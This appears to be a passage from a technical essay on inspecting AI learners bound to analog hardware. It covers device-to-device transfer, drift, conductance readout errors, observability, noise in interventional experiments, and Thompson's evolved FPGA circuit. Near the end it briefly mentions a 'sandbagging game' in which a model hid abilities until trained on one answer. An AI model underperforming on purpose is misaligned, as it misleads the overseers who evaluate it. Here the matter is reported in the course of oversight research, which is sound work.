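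Settings fitted to one device can perform worse on another than settings trained without regard to any device's flaws. Xu and colleagues also trained the network on an ideal digital model that ignored manufacturing errors. The resulting settings scored 68.6% on a faulty virtual device, ten points higher than the dual-adaptive settings scored when moved to a different device.

### Why flat minima transfer

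Training adjusts a network's settings to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The loss is like the height of a landscape whose horizontal directions are the settings. Two valleys can be equally deep even if one is narrow and the other broad. Sharpness is the steepness of a valley's walls. Xu and colleagues measure it by λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

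Many differences between devices act as if someone had nudged the settings. If a phase shifter on the second device adds 0.1 radians of its own, its effect is the same as that of a setting 0.1 radians too high. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so for a small displacement δ the loss rises by at most about

½ λ_max ‖δ‖².

In the 2026 figures, λ_max was 252.4 after dual-adaptive training and 0.6 after sharpness-aware in-situ training. A displacement of total length 0.1 could therefore raise the loss by up to 1.26 after dual-adaptive training and up to 0.003 after sharpness-aware training. The approximation fails for large displacements, but it explains why the loss rises so much more at the sharper minimum.

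Sharpness-aware training finds the basin by repeating two steps. It first moves the settings a short distance in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to correct the original settings. This lowers the worst loss nearby as well as the loss at the settings themselves. Training purely in software took 513.8 seconds with the second gradient calculation and 356.1 seconds without it.

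This explanation is limited because some flaws do not resemble a change in any setting. A badly proportioned beam splitter, for example, may alter the light in ways that no phase shifter can match. Bashir and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly small manufacturing errors disturbed each trained circuit. In two of their tasks, sharpness-aware training roughly halved the sensitivity compared with training on a single chip. In a third, where the circuit had to reproduce a given matrix, it made almost no difference (0.104 against 0.103), so transfer still has to be tested even when flatness gives reason to expect it.

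### Binding as a design choice

The large gap in the Xu example came from the training method, since the mesh was the same in both cases. Bashir and colleagues explain with a simple model what a chip-specific correction does to every other chip. Suppose that settings perfect for the ideal design would have an average squared error of ℓ₀ on manufactured chips, and that adjusting the settings for one chip can remove a fraction *f* of it. Then, for small manufacturing errors,

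loss on own chip ≈ (1 − f)ℓ₀, loss on other chips ≈ (1 + f)ℓ₀.

The reason is easiest to see when *f* is 1. Chip A's flaws produce an error *a*, and training cancels it by adding −*a*. Chip B has its own error *b*, so with A's settings its error is *b* − *a*. Because the two errors are unrelated, B's squared error is on average twice what it would have been without any correction, an increase equal to A's reduction.

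Bashir and colleagues define their transfer gap as the loss on other chips minus the loss on the training chip. The gap is 2*f*ℓ₀ in this model. In their simulations, it was 97% of the predicted value at moderate manufacturing variation and 72% at the highest level.

The proposed remedy, ensemble training, keeps the learner from fitting one particular chip. At each training step, the program generates new virtual chips, 16 in the main version, and adjusts one shared group of settings to reduce the average loss. In the banknote task, settings trained on a single chip scored at least 99.9% on that chip at every level of variation between chips, but at the highest level they averaged only 67.9% on unfamiliar chips. Ensemble-trained settings averaged 93.7% on the same unfamiliar chips. When variation was small, every method averaged above 99.5%, so manufacturing chips more uniformly can also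 make a bound system portable.

Settings trained to work across many chips can be less precise than settings trained for one. When the circuit had to reproduce a matrix, single-chip training reduced the relative error on that chip to about one part in a million. At a low level of variation between chips, the same settings had a mean error of 0.131 on other chips, and ensemble training reduced that only to 0.085. A classifier can tolerate errors of this size, but developers whose task needs an exact transformation would have good reason to fit each chip separately. Ensemble training also needs a reasonably accurate description of how chips vary. In one test, wrong assumptions about how the errors were correlated reduced its advantage.

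In simulations for *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022), Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly trained one very faulty optical network so that the trained model also ran on networks with different faults. The method tolerated errors up to five times as large as those of fabrication at the time.

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a memristor crossbar design, says that a key advantage of training with the chip in the loop is that the weights absorb the chip's fixed faults. Borders, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) write that accounting for the hardware's faults during training recovers performance "at the cost of solution generality". Neither statement gives the size of a gap, and the measurements of writing error mentioned earlier cover only one contribution to it. There is a clear reason to expect learners on memristors to be bound to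 their devices, but all the gaps calculated above come from simulated photonics.

Commercial interest sometimes favours learners that are not bound to one device. Xu and colleagues point out that manufacturers like to train once and install the result in many devices. A buyer of thousands of sensors wants portable settings for much the same reason as an inspector does. A laboratory that runs one large machine has no such motive, and whether anyone should require it to make its settings transferable is a question for the design stage.

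### The same device at another time or temperature

Recorded settings can also fail on the device they came from. Xu and colleagues took measurements from a fabricated chip, which are stronger evidence than results from the simulated mesh, although the chip was tiny. It held 16 microrings in a four-by-four grid, and the 2024 account describes using four of them. A microring is a small loop of waveguide that draws light of one wavelength out of a passing beam. A heater sets the weight by shifting that wavelength. The room also heats the ring, so when the room temperature changes, the same heater current gives a different weight.

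The researchers trained this network in software to recognize handwritten digits, using a deliberately crude model. They measured how current affected one ring and assumed that every other ring behaved the same way. At 22 °C, the temperature of that measurement, the network scored 80.0% on the chip after ordinary training and 97.0% after sharpness-aware training. This was a small test of transfer between rings on one chip. The result is evidence that flat minima help with manufacturing differences, but it is weaker evidence about transfer between chips.

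When they then changed the temperature, accuracy with ordinary training fell as low as 17.0% between 21 and 23 °C in the 2026 version (7.0% in the 2024 version). Guessing would score about 10%. Sharpness-aware training kept its accuracy over the same range. With the temperature controller removed and the room at 20 °C, ordinary training scored 52.0% and sharpness-aware training scored 91.0%. Training with added random noise, a common way to make networks robust, scored 73.0%.

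The ordinary settings were more accurate at 20 °C than at their worst point between 21 and 23 °C, even though 20 °C is further from the calibration temperature. Accuracy evidently does not have to fall steadily with distance from that temperature, so testing only the two ends of a temperature range is not enough.

In a transfer test, a temperature difference of one degree between two laboratories could be mistaken for evidence that a learner is bound to its device. So could other disturbances, such as a slight misalignment. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues used a display and a light modulator on an optical bench. Rotating one against the other by one degree cut accuracy from 98.0% to 43.0% after ordinary training but had no effect after sharpness-aware training.

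To test for changes over time, an inspector can run the same frozen device on the same inputs at intervals and across its working temperatures, and keep a record of the original settings. If writing those settings back to the device restores the old behaviour, the learned state had drifted; otherwise, something else about the device or its surroundings has changed. Ulmann and colleagues expect drifting weights to require periodic retraining or recalibration. The inspector then has to repeat the test after each recalibration.

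### What small classifiers cannot show

Digit classification tolerates small errors. The network scores ten classes and reports the highest, so its answer changes only if an error in the scores exceeds the winning class's lead. Bashir and colleagues confirmed that label changes were most common where this lead was small compared with the typical shift between chips. A system that writes text makes a long series of such choices, each of which depends on the ones before. If a second device had an independent 0.1% chance of choosing a different token at each step, it would reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly only about 37% of the time. Many of the altered answers would be harmless variants, but a test on single images cannot show how many.

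Rare behaviour is even harder to check. If two devices agreed on all 10,000 test images, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a large system would differ from its copy about 300 times per million questions, and those differences could include the failures an inspector was looking for.

The experiments also passed signals through few analog layers in succession. In the simulated mesh, only the last layer was optical. Ulmann and colleagues argue that an ideal analog accelerator would keep signals in analog form until the final output, because conversion uses energy, and that the signals would then have to stay usable despite noise and variation across many layers. Errors might build up, or a large network might have enough redundancy to absorb them. Xu and colleagues report results for ResNet18, a deeper image network. After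 a temperature drop of 0.25 °C, its accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of object was 10.6% with ordinary training and 83.4% with sharpness-aware training. This is encouraging for the method, but it tests a change in temperature, not a move to another device.

The banknote task produced the most troublesome result for inspection. At a high level of variation, the ensemble-trained settings classified 98.1% of notes correctly on unfamiliar chips, but the circuits on those chips scored only 58.7% on a measure of how closely they matched the intended circuit, where 100% is a perfect match. The answers were still nearly all correct even though the computation behind them had changed a lot. A probe or an explanation developed on one chip could therefore be wrong about the next, even when the two chips give the same answer in nearly every case. An inspector who relies on internal signals has to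 repeat the transfer test on those signals too.

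## Reading the learned state out of the hardware

A transfer test starts from a list of recorded settings, which someone has to measure on an analog device. This list is the closest thing to a weight file that an inspector can have. Its value depends on the error in each measurement and on how much of the device's behaviour the settings would determine even if the measurements were exact.

### From a voltage to a number

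To read a memristor or phase-change cell, a circuit applies a small known voltage V across it and measures the current I. By Ohm's law, the cell's conductance is I/V. A phase-change cell holds its value in a speck of material whose crystalline part conducts well and whose amorphous part conducts poorly. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) read such cells at 0.1 volts. The conductances were below 50 microsiemens (µS), so the currents were below 5 microamperes.

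A converter then turns the current into a number. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip in which the current drives an oscillator that speeds up as the current increases. A counter counts the oscillations during a 512-nanosecond pulse. The designers took 80 counts as the largest conductance they could rely on from a single cell, so one count is 1.25% of the full range. Each weight occupies four cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones.

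The chip selects 256 cells at a time. At that rate, the read pulses for all 262,144 cells in one of its 64 cores would take less than a millisecond, so speed is not the obstacle to reading them out.

The chip has this circuitry because its makers program it from a file and must check each cell after writing it. A circuit that adjusts itself by a local rule can learn without anyone reading its conductances, so its builders may not have included a way to read them unless they planned to inspect the circuit.

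### Where the errors come from

Even an undisturbed cell gives a slightly different current each time it is read. This read noise is strongest at low frequencies, so averaging over a longer time helps less than it would if the readings were independent. *Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility* (2024) compares the read noise of tantalum-oxide memristors with a target resolution of 2 µS. Cells at the high and low ends of the conductance range mostly met the target, while cells in the middle often missed it. The noise also varied as much from one switching cycle to the next as between devices. An inspector therefore cannot measure a cell's noise once and rely on that figure after the device has learned something new.

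Drift is slower and more regular. In phase-change cells the conductance falls with time *t* after programming as

G(t) = G(t₀)(t/t₀)^(−ν).

Syed and colleagues designed their cells to suppress drift, and the median drift exponent ν in one version was 0.006. A cell with that exponent loses about 4% of its conductance between one minute and one day after programming. With an exponent ten times larger, it would lose 35%. Drift depends on the ratio of the two times, so a cell changes about as much between one minute and one hour after programming as it does over the next two and a half days. If every cell drifted alike, a single multiplication would correct the list. Le Gallo and colleagues applied such a correction to each core, but the error still grew because the cells drifted at different rates.

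Memristors that conduct through a thin filament drift less predictably. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) set 3,456 of them to conductances between 16 and 100 µS. After 90 days, 90.7% had moved by less than 3 µS, which is 3.6% of that range. Most of the larger shifts happened early, since 5.9% of the devices had already moved at least 3 µS by the eighth day.

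Wire resistance causes a different kind of error, one that depends on the current drawn by the rest of the array. Current flowing along a wire lowers the voltage, so cells further along receive less. The loss also grows with the size of the array. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) reports a simulation in which the programming voltage at the far corner drops by 1.3% in an array with 64 rows and columns, and by up to 3% in one with 128. Reading one cell at a time keeps the current and the loss small, but in normal operation hundreds of cells share the wire and the loss changes with every input.

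Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulated a column of 512 phase-change cells in this normal mode. They measured error as the standard deviation of the output error divided by that of the correct output. Wire resistance alone gave an error of 2.31%, and the full circuit without read noise gave 2.54%. Read noise, modelled on measurements of real cells, contributed an error of similar size, but the combined error was less than the sum of the circuit and read-noise errors.

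The converter's precision limits every reading. A converter with *b* bits divides its range into 2^b steps, and rounding to the nearest step produces an error with a standard deviation of 1/(√12 · 2^b) of full range, or 1.8% for 4 bits and 0.11% for 8. Real converters also have uneven steps. *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied a memristor chip whose 4-bit converters each measured the summed current of up to nine cells. When the correct sum was 6, the converter gave its top level 90% of the time. But sums of 5 had produced that level more often in total, so the researchers assigned it to 5, accepting that most sixes would be read as fives. This is a sensible compromise for a neural network, because low sums are far more common, but an inspector who wants an accurate list of the cells would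 need a better converter.

Finally, reading a device can change its state, because a read pulse is a weaker write pulse. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) cites work extrapolating that the high-resistance state of filament memristors stays stable for years at read voltages up to 0.35 volts. Wei and colleagues saw very little shift over 250 seconds at 0.3 volts. They then deliberately stressed the cells at 1.3 volts and put the resulting shifts into a model of an image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 87% to 66%.

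Individual cells can be much worse than the average. *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars* (2024) describes some memristors that switched state after fewer than ten reads and others that held after 10,000. Reads were safer with the polarity that pushes a cell towards high resistance. How a cell was programmed also matters. Renaudineau and colleagues read a trained array every two seconds for 25 hours, about 45,000 reads per cell. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point for a network trained with weak pulses that only lower the conductance, but fell by nearly three points when the same weights had been programmed conventionally. An inspector needs far fewer reads than 45,000 per cell. Running the same test inputs before and after the readout would show whether the readout had changed the behaviour being tested.

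### How read errors add up

Suppose an inspector reads every weight with an error of 1% of full range, and a typical weight is 20% of full range. How much would a software copy built from those readings differ from the device?

One output of a layer is y = Σ w_i x_i, where the x_i are the inputs and the w_i the weights. The copy uses w_i + δ_i in place of w_i, so its output is wrong by Σ δ_i x_i. If the read errors δ_i are independent and average zero, and the weights are also scattered around zero, both sums grow with the square root of the number of inputs. The number of inputs then cancels out of the ratio, and the relative error of the output is

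0.01 / 0.20 = 5%.

Now suppose that the network has 20 such layers, that their errors are independent of one another, and that each layer passes on the relative error it receives without enlarging or reducing it. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is 5% × √20, or about 22%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different totals:

| Changed assumption | Error after 20 layers |
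|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Each layer enlarges the error it receives by 10% | 73% |
| Each layer reduces the error it receives by 10% | 11% |
| The errors of all layers push the same way | 100% |
| Each weight is the difference of two cells, each read with a 1% error | 32% |
| The inspector averages 100 readings with independent noise | 2.2% |

The calculation assumes that errors are small, so the larger totals are only warnings. The last row is optimistic because averaging does not remove drift or a converter's fixed faults, and reduces low-frequency noise more slowly than the square-root rule predicts.

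Systematic errors can be milder or far worse than random ones. If every reading is 1% below its true value, the layer's output is only 1% too small. But if every reading is too high by 1% of full range, and a layer has 512 equal positive inputs, the errors add up while the weights largely cancel. The error is then 5% × √512 of the signal, which is more than 100%. Storing each weight as the difference of two cells removes this offset. Errors from wire resistance depend on the inputs, so they also violate the independence assumption. In simulations of two language models, BERT and ALBERT, Luquin and colleagues found that training with random noise protected the models well against read noise but less well against wire resistance.

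A 22% error in the final signals does not mean that 22% of the answers change. Errors in writing weights affect a network in the same way as errors in reading them, and Le Gallo and colleagues measured the effect of writing errors. Their chip was only about as precise as a digital one with weights of 3 to 4 bits, yet it classified 92.81% of small colour photographs correctly, compared with 93.67% in software. They had trained the network with added noise so that it would tolerate such errors. A second network, which used all 64 cores to caption pictures, matched the software's average scores but wrote some different captions.

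### What a perfect list would leave out

Le Gallo and colleagues also have a way to separate errors in the weights from everything else. They sent 2,048 random inputs *x* through each core, recorded the outputs *y*, and calculated the weights Ŵ that best explained them. If W is the intended list of weights, the total error splits into two parts:

y − Wx = (Ŵx − Wx) + (y − Ŵx).

The part in the first bracket comes from wrongly written weights. The part in the second includes the effects of uneven converters, read noise, leakage and wire resistance, which no list of weights can account for. This second part was negligible compared with the first when each weight used one cell, but it became noticeable with two cells per weight because the weights were written more accurately. Similarly, an inspector with better readout would still be unable to account for the second part.

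The limit was not severe for this chip, since a simulation with only the measured weight errors and 8-bit rounding nearly reproduced the chip's accuracy on the photographs. But the chip also stores settings that correct for manufacturing differences between its converters. These settings affect the chip's behavior, so a useful snapshot would have to include them.

The converters can matter more than the cells. In simulations by Wei and colleagues based on measured noise, a large image classifier failed when groups of eight converters shared settings. It scored 82% when each converter had its own settings, against 83% without the noise. A simulated drone with shared settings flew less than 20 metres on average before crashing, compared with 691 metres with separate settings.

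A little of the voltage drops across the transistor that selects each cell, so the cell contributes slightly less current than its conductance implies. Luquin and colleagues correct for this with a simple formula and find the effect small, but a single formula doesn't capture differences between transistors. Stray coupling, such as heat spreading from one element to its neighbours, isn't a property of any single cell, so a cell-by-cell list leaves it out.

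Every list also needs to include the temperature at which it was read. Syed and colleagues' measurements of the amorphous material in their cells imply that its conductance changes by about 3.7% per degree near room temperature. A thin conducting film beside the material cut this to about 1.3%. A temperature difference of a few degrees between the readout and the behaviour under investigation could therefore produce a larger error than the 1% assumed above.

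There is nevertheless direct evidence that a list of conductances can be enough for a small network. Renaudineau and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to tell four species of bear apart, using the memristor array to do the multiplications. They then repeated the training, but read out the conductances and did the multiplications in software. The learning curves and final accuracies, averaged over five runs, matched. Accuracy on the chip ranged from 65.3% to 76.7% across those runs, so the comparison could have missed small differences. The same researchers' two-layer networks provide no further evidence, because software did all their multiplications.

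Their experiments also show that conductance doesn't fully describe a memristor's state. After many cycles of resetting, the same train of weak pulses lowered a memristor's conductance further than before. Two cells with equal conductance but different histories may therefore respond differently to the next round of training. A list of conductances that is sufficient to re-run a frozen device may not be sufficient to predict how it will go on learning.

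### Observability

Readout is possible only if the hardware is what control theory calls observable, meaning that its internal state can be worked out from its outputs. In the simplest case, the state is a list *s* of *n* numbers that changes at each step by s(t+1) = A s(t), and the measurements are y(t) = C s(t), where A and C are matrices. The first *n* measurements are C s(0), CA s(0), …, CA^(n−1) s(0). They determine the starting state s(0) if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) has rank *n*, meaning that it gives *n* independent equations for the *n* unknowns.

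If two cells always receive the same voltage and feed the same wire, an inspector can measure only the sum of their conductances, G₁ + G₂, and repeating the measurement won't separate them. If the inspector can drive the cells one at a time, two measurements are enough. The fit that Le Gallo and colleagues used works for the same reason. Each output of a core depends on 256 weights, and they could choose as many independent inputs as they liked.

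An unobservable difference may be harmless. In a network with several layers, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output the same, so an inspector who only wants to predict behaviour does not need to know which arrangement the network has. Other unobservable differences affect later learning. Renaudineau and colleagues store each weight as the difference between two conductances, G⁺ − G⁻, and train by lowering one or the other. Two pairs with the same difference give the same output now, but the pair with lower conductances can be trained less from there.

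The rank condition gives a yes-or-no answer and does not account for noise, so a quantity that is observable in theory may be impossible to recover with real instruments if it barely affects the output. Fischer and colleagues list observability among the properties that determine which training method suits a physical system, so a builder who wants to use a particular method may have to provide some of the access that an inspector needs.

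Hardware described as brain-like varies widely in how easily its learned state can be read. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth are neuromorphic chips (chips organised around networks of artificial neurons) that store their weights as bits in ordinary on-chip memory. If the maker provides a way to read that memory, the weights can be copied exactly.

Electrodes in a culture of living neurons record voltages mostly from nearby cells. They do not measure the strengths of the synapses, the connections between neurons where much of the learning is thought to be stored. Researchers have to infer those strengths from which cells tend to fire after which others. In a culture with 100,000 neurons, 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron and 1,000 electrodes, they would have to infer 100 million strengths from 1,000 voltages at a time. A longer recording supplies more data, but the culture keeps changing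 during the recording, and researchers cannot stop its learning as cleanly as they can on a chip.

### Could scanning copy more than imitation does?

Hinton expects that a mortal machine's knowledge can be transferred only by distillation, the imitation of its outputs. According to the LessWrong post *Hinton* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer "the gears to ascension", his reason is that such a machine has learned to use its own hardware's errors. The writer accepts this but thinks that a physical scan of the chip, like those engineers use to examine processors, could capture more of its knowledge than distillation. A trained AI system would have to convert the scan into settings for the new hardware, and distillation could then improve the result.

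Hinton and the LessWrong writer both allow that the copy would be inexact. Hinton's argument is strongest against moving the settings to another device, where the transfer gaps in simulated photonics support him. But an inspector may only want a software copy, which can include the original's flaws if someone has measured them. The single-layer result of Renaudineau and colleagues supports the LessWrong writer on this point, at least for small arrays with good electrical access. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) likewise cites an attack that extracted individual weights from a crossbar by physical probing.

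The case for scanning is weaker when the hardware can't be accessed electrically. Syed and colleagues cut thin slices from their phase-change cells and could distinguish amorphous from recrystallised regions under an electron microscope. But cutting a slice destroys the cell, and the ion beam used can make material amorphous, so they finished with a gentler beam to limit the damage. They compared fully switched states, whereas a learned weight may lie anywhere between them. Some conductances in their design are also very sensitive to the radius of the amorphous region, so a small error in measuring it from the image would cause a large error in the weight.

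If the hardware's operations do not match those of a digital network step by step, running a scanned copy would also require simulating the hardware's physics. Momeni and colleagues warn that the computation needed for such simulations can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Distillation avoids the simulation because it needs only inputs and outputs.

None of these experiments compared a scanned copy with a distilled copy of the same device, so the LessWrong writer's main claim is untested. Testing it matters for inspection because distillation can reproduce only behaviour that shows up in the examples it uses, and a dangerous response to one rare input may never appear among them. A readout would record the conductances that produce that response even if no one had thought to try the input.

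## Studying the mechanism on the running device

Even an accurate list of a device's conductances does not explain how the device uses them. To find out, an inspector has to experiment by changing something inside the device, observing the effect on its behaviour, and then undoing the change. With a device-bound learner, the inspector has to run these experiments on the original, which is noisy, may change between trials, and cannot be replaced if an experiment damages it.

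### Experimenting on the original

The inspector first freezes learning, runs a set of test inputs, and records the outputs and any internal signals that the hardware exposes. The inspector then disables one part or clamps it (holds it at a fixed value) and runs the same inputs again. After restoring the part, the inspector runs the inputs a third time. If the first and third results differ by more than the usual noise, the device changed during the experiment, and the comparison between the first and second runs is unreliable.

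Changing a signal is much safer than changing the learned state. A node held at 0.2 volts normally returns to its own voltage when the inspector releases it, but an altered conductance stays altered until someone writes the old value back. That write has the usual error, and every rewrite uses up some of a memristor's limited life.

Several methods for inspecting digital models still work if an inspector can measure the hardware's internal signals. The inspector can record voltages on the device and use an ordinary computer to train probes and sparse autoencoders on them. But noise can prevent a probe from detecting information that is present, so finding nothing is weaker evidence that the information is absent than it would be on a digital model.

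Gradients are harder to get, but the inspector can estimate them by raising and lowering one input slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. This takes at least two runs for every input, and more if there is noise. There is a shortcut for some physical systems. The review *Beyond Silicon* describes how the researchers Li and Mao obtained training gradients for networks of beams with adjustable stiffness directly from the mechanical response, without a digital twin.

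Activation patching and steering need write access to internal signals, which the builders have to provide. IBM's phase-change chip converts each core's output into numbers, so patching between cores could be as simple as replacing those numbers. Patching is harder in a circuit that settles as a whole, because it has no earlier and later layers. The effect of clamping one node spreads in every direction, so the inspector cannot study only the downstream effects. The self-adjusting circuits can at least hold their output nodes at chosen voltages, because their learning rule requires it.

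Inspectors cannot use methods that compare two versions of a model unless someone recorded the earlier version. They can still train the model further, and in the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities. But training changes the only original, so inspectors should leave it until last, or first test that they can restore the old learned state.

### What noise costs

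Suppose clamping a part changes the average output by *d*, and repeated runs under the same conditions vary with standard deviation *s*. This variation occurs even when the inputs are identical. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) explains that it can arise in the input and output channels of the hardware neurons and in the connections between them.

The inspector runs the device *n* times with the clamp and *n* times without it. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to reach it four times out of five. Solving for *n* gives

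n = 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16(s/d)²

runs per condition. An effect as large as the noise therefore takes 16 runs per condition, and an effect a tenth as large takes about 1,600. A deterministic digital copy needs one run of each condition for a given input, since any difference must come from the intervention.

The formula accounts for random noise but not drift. If all the runs without the clamp come first, a slow change in the device will look like an effect of the clamp. Running the two conditions in random order largely avoids this.

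Searching for an important part takes far more runs than testing one suspected part. With 1,000 parts to test, a 5% significance level would produce about 50 false alarms even if none of the parts mattered. Dividing that level by 1,000 keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but raises the 16 in the formula to about 48. Detecting effects a tenth as large as the noise would then take 4,800 runs with each part clamped, or 4.8 million in all. At a millisecond per run, this takes 80 minutes. At five seconds per run, it takes about nine months, during which the device would probably drift.

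### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reports an early example of a circuit adapted to one piece of hardware. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of cells whose functions and connections are set by bits in a memory. The circuit was confined to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid, and 1,800 bits fully specified what those 100 cells did and how they were connected.

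The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond. Many people thought that 100 cells could not distinguish waves so much slower than the cells themselves.

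Thompson started with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how far its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 were mutated combinations of high-scoring strings. None of the original 50 could do the task at all. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 its behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

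Like in-situ training, the scoring used only the real chip's output, so evolution could exploit any physical behavior of the silicon. The cells were designed to act as logic gates, but they are made of transistors, which are analog components. The circuit had no clock to delay each step until the voltages settled, so the cells did not have to behave digitally.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires that could lead to the output. About half of the cells and wires had no such path. He then used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped. It repeated this to find the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. The 32 cells left unclamped included some with no path to the output, yet clamping one of these badly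 damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Noise also interfered with the search. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the automatic tests to detect, even though these tests were longer than those used during evolution. The program therefore clamped these cells one after another, and by the end their combined effect was obvious. Thompson had to step in and watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. The formula above shows why small effects are hard to detect. If ten cells each have an effect a tenth as large as the noise, and the effects add up, 16 runs per condition will usually reveal the loss of all ten, but detecting the loss of any one takes 1,600.

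Thompson also loaded the final population of 50 strings into a different region of the same chip. The previously best string scored about 7% worse there, but another was within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was therefore adapted to the region where it evolved, but it did not fail elsewhere.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, because it could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature. It worked over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had been exposed to during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to zero. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

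### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit kept time. They found that it also did worse on a second chip of the same type. They then drew the 1,800 bits as a three-part diagram of ordinary logic gates. According to the diagram, two parts should become still within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The third part, a loop that held the output, was also still while the input was high.

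This made the circuit's behaviour very puzzling. The output changed only after the input had gone low again, and it was correct within 200 nanoseconds, even for a single pulse. Although nothing seemed to be happening at the time, something in the chip must have registered whether the input had been high for 50 or 500 microseconds.

They checked this by measuring the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling the tones apart, and saw no activity during the pulse. To catch pulses too short to see at the pin, they built a small detector from two spare cells, and it detected none in the loops.

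A software simulation of the circuit never reproduced its behaviour, even when the researchers varied the time delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. A version built from separate chips did not work either. The researchers then went back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor could not do this, although the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

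Thompson and Layzell eventually understood most of the circuit. When the input goes low, the first part begins to oscillate, and how it starts depends on the length of the pulse. The other two parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could model this step in simulation. The timing of the signals between the parts is critical. The unconnected cells lie next to these signals' paths, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping those cells. But they could not explain how the length of the pulse affected the start of the oscillation. They ruled out hidden activity and self-heating, and guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

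Throughout this work the researchers had an exact copy of the 1,800-bit configuration file. It recorded every intended connection and function, but not the physical property that the circuit used to keep time. Even a perfect readout of a device's settings can therefore omit the mechanism an inspector wants to understand.

Thompson's experiment was an extreme case because he deliberately placed no constraints on the circuit's structure. A crossbar with defined layers and converters between them gives learning fewer chances to exploit such effects. A software version of the single-layer memristor classifier described earlier, using the measured conductances, worked about as well as the hardware, so the classifier cannot have depended much on anything else.

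The analysis was incomplete but still useful. Thompson and Layzell judged it very unlikely that the circuit would work for months and then suddenly misbehave, because every high half of the input wave forces it back into the same stable logic state. An inspector may similarly be able to answer a particular safety question without knowing the whole mechanism.

### Testing the methods on a chip that people understand

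Thompson and Layzell were studying a circuit that nobody understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip whose workings engineers know completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They studied it running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

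The simulation was based on a physical scan by another team, which had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out the connections of 3,510 transistors accurately enough for the simulation to run the games. The scan succeeded, but a digital chip is an easy case because a transistor's behaviour follows from its position and connections, with no learned conductance to measure.

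Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each transistor carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it happens to need that operation.

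The methods based on recordings had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which chip regions influence one another found some real connections, but missed the obvious influence of the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic) on the other registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of the patterns matched the processor's clock and its memory read-write signal, but this revealed little about how the processor works.

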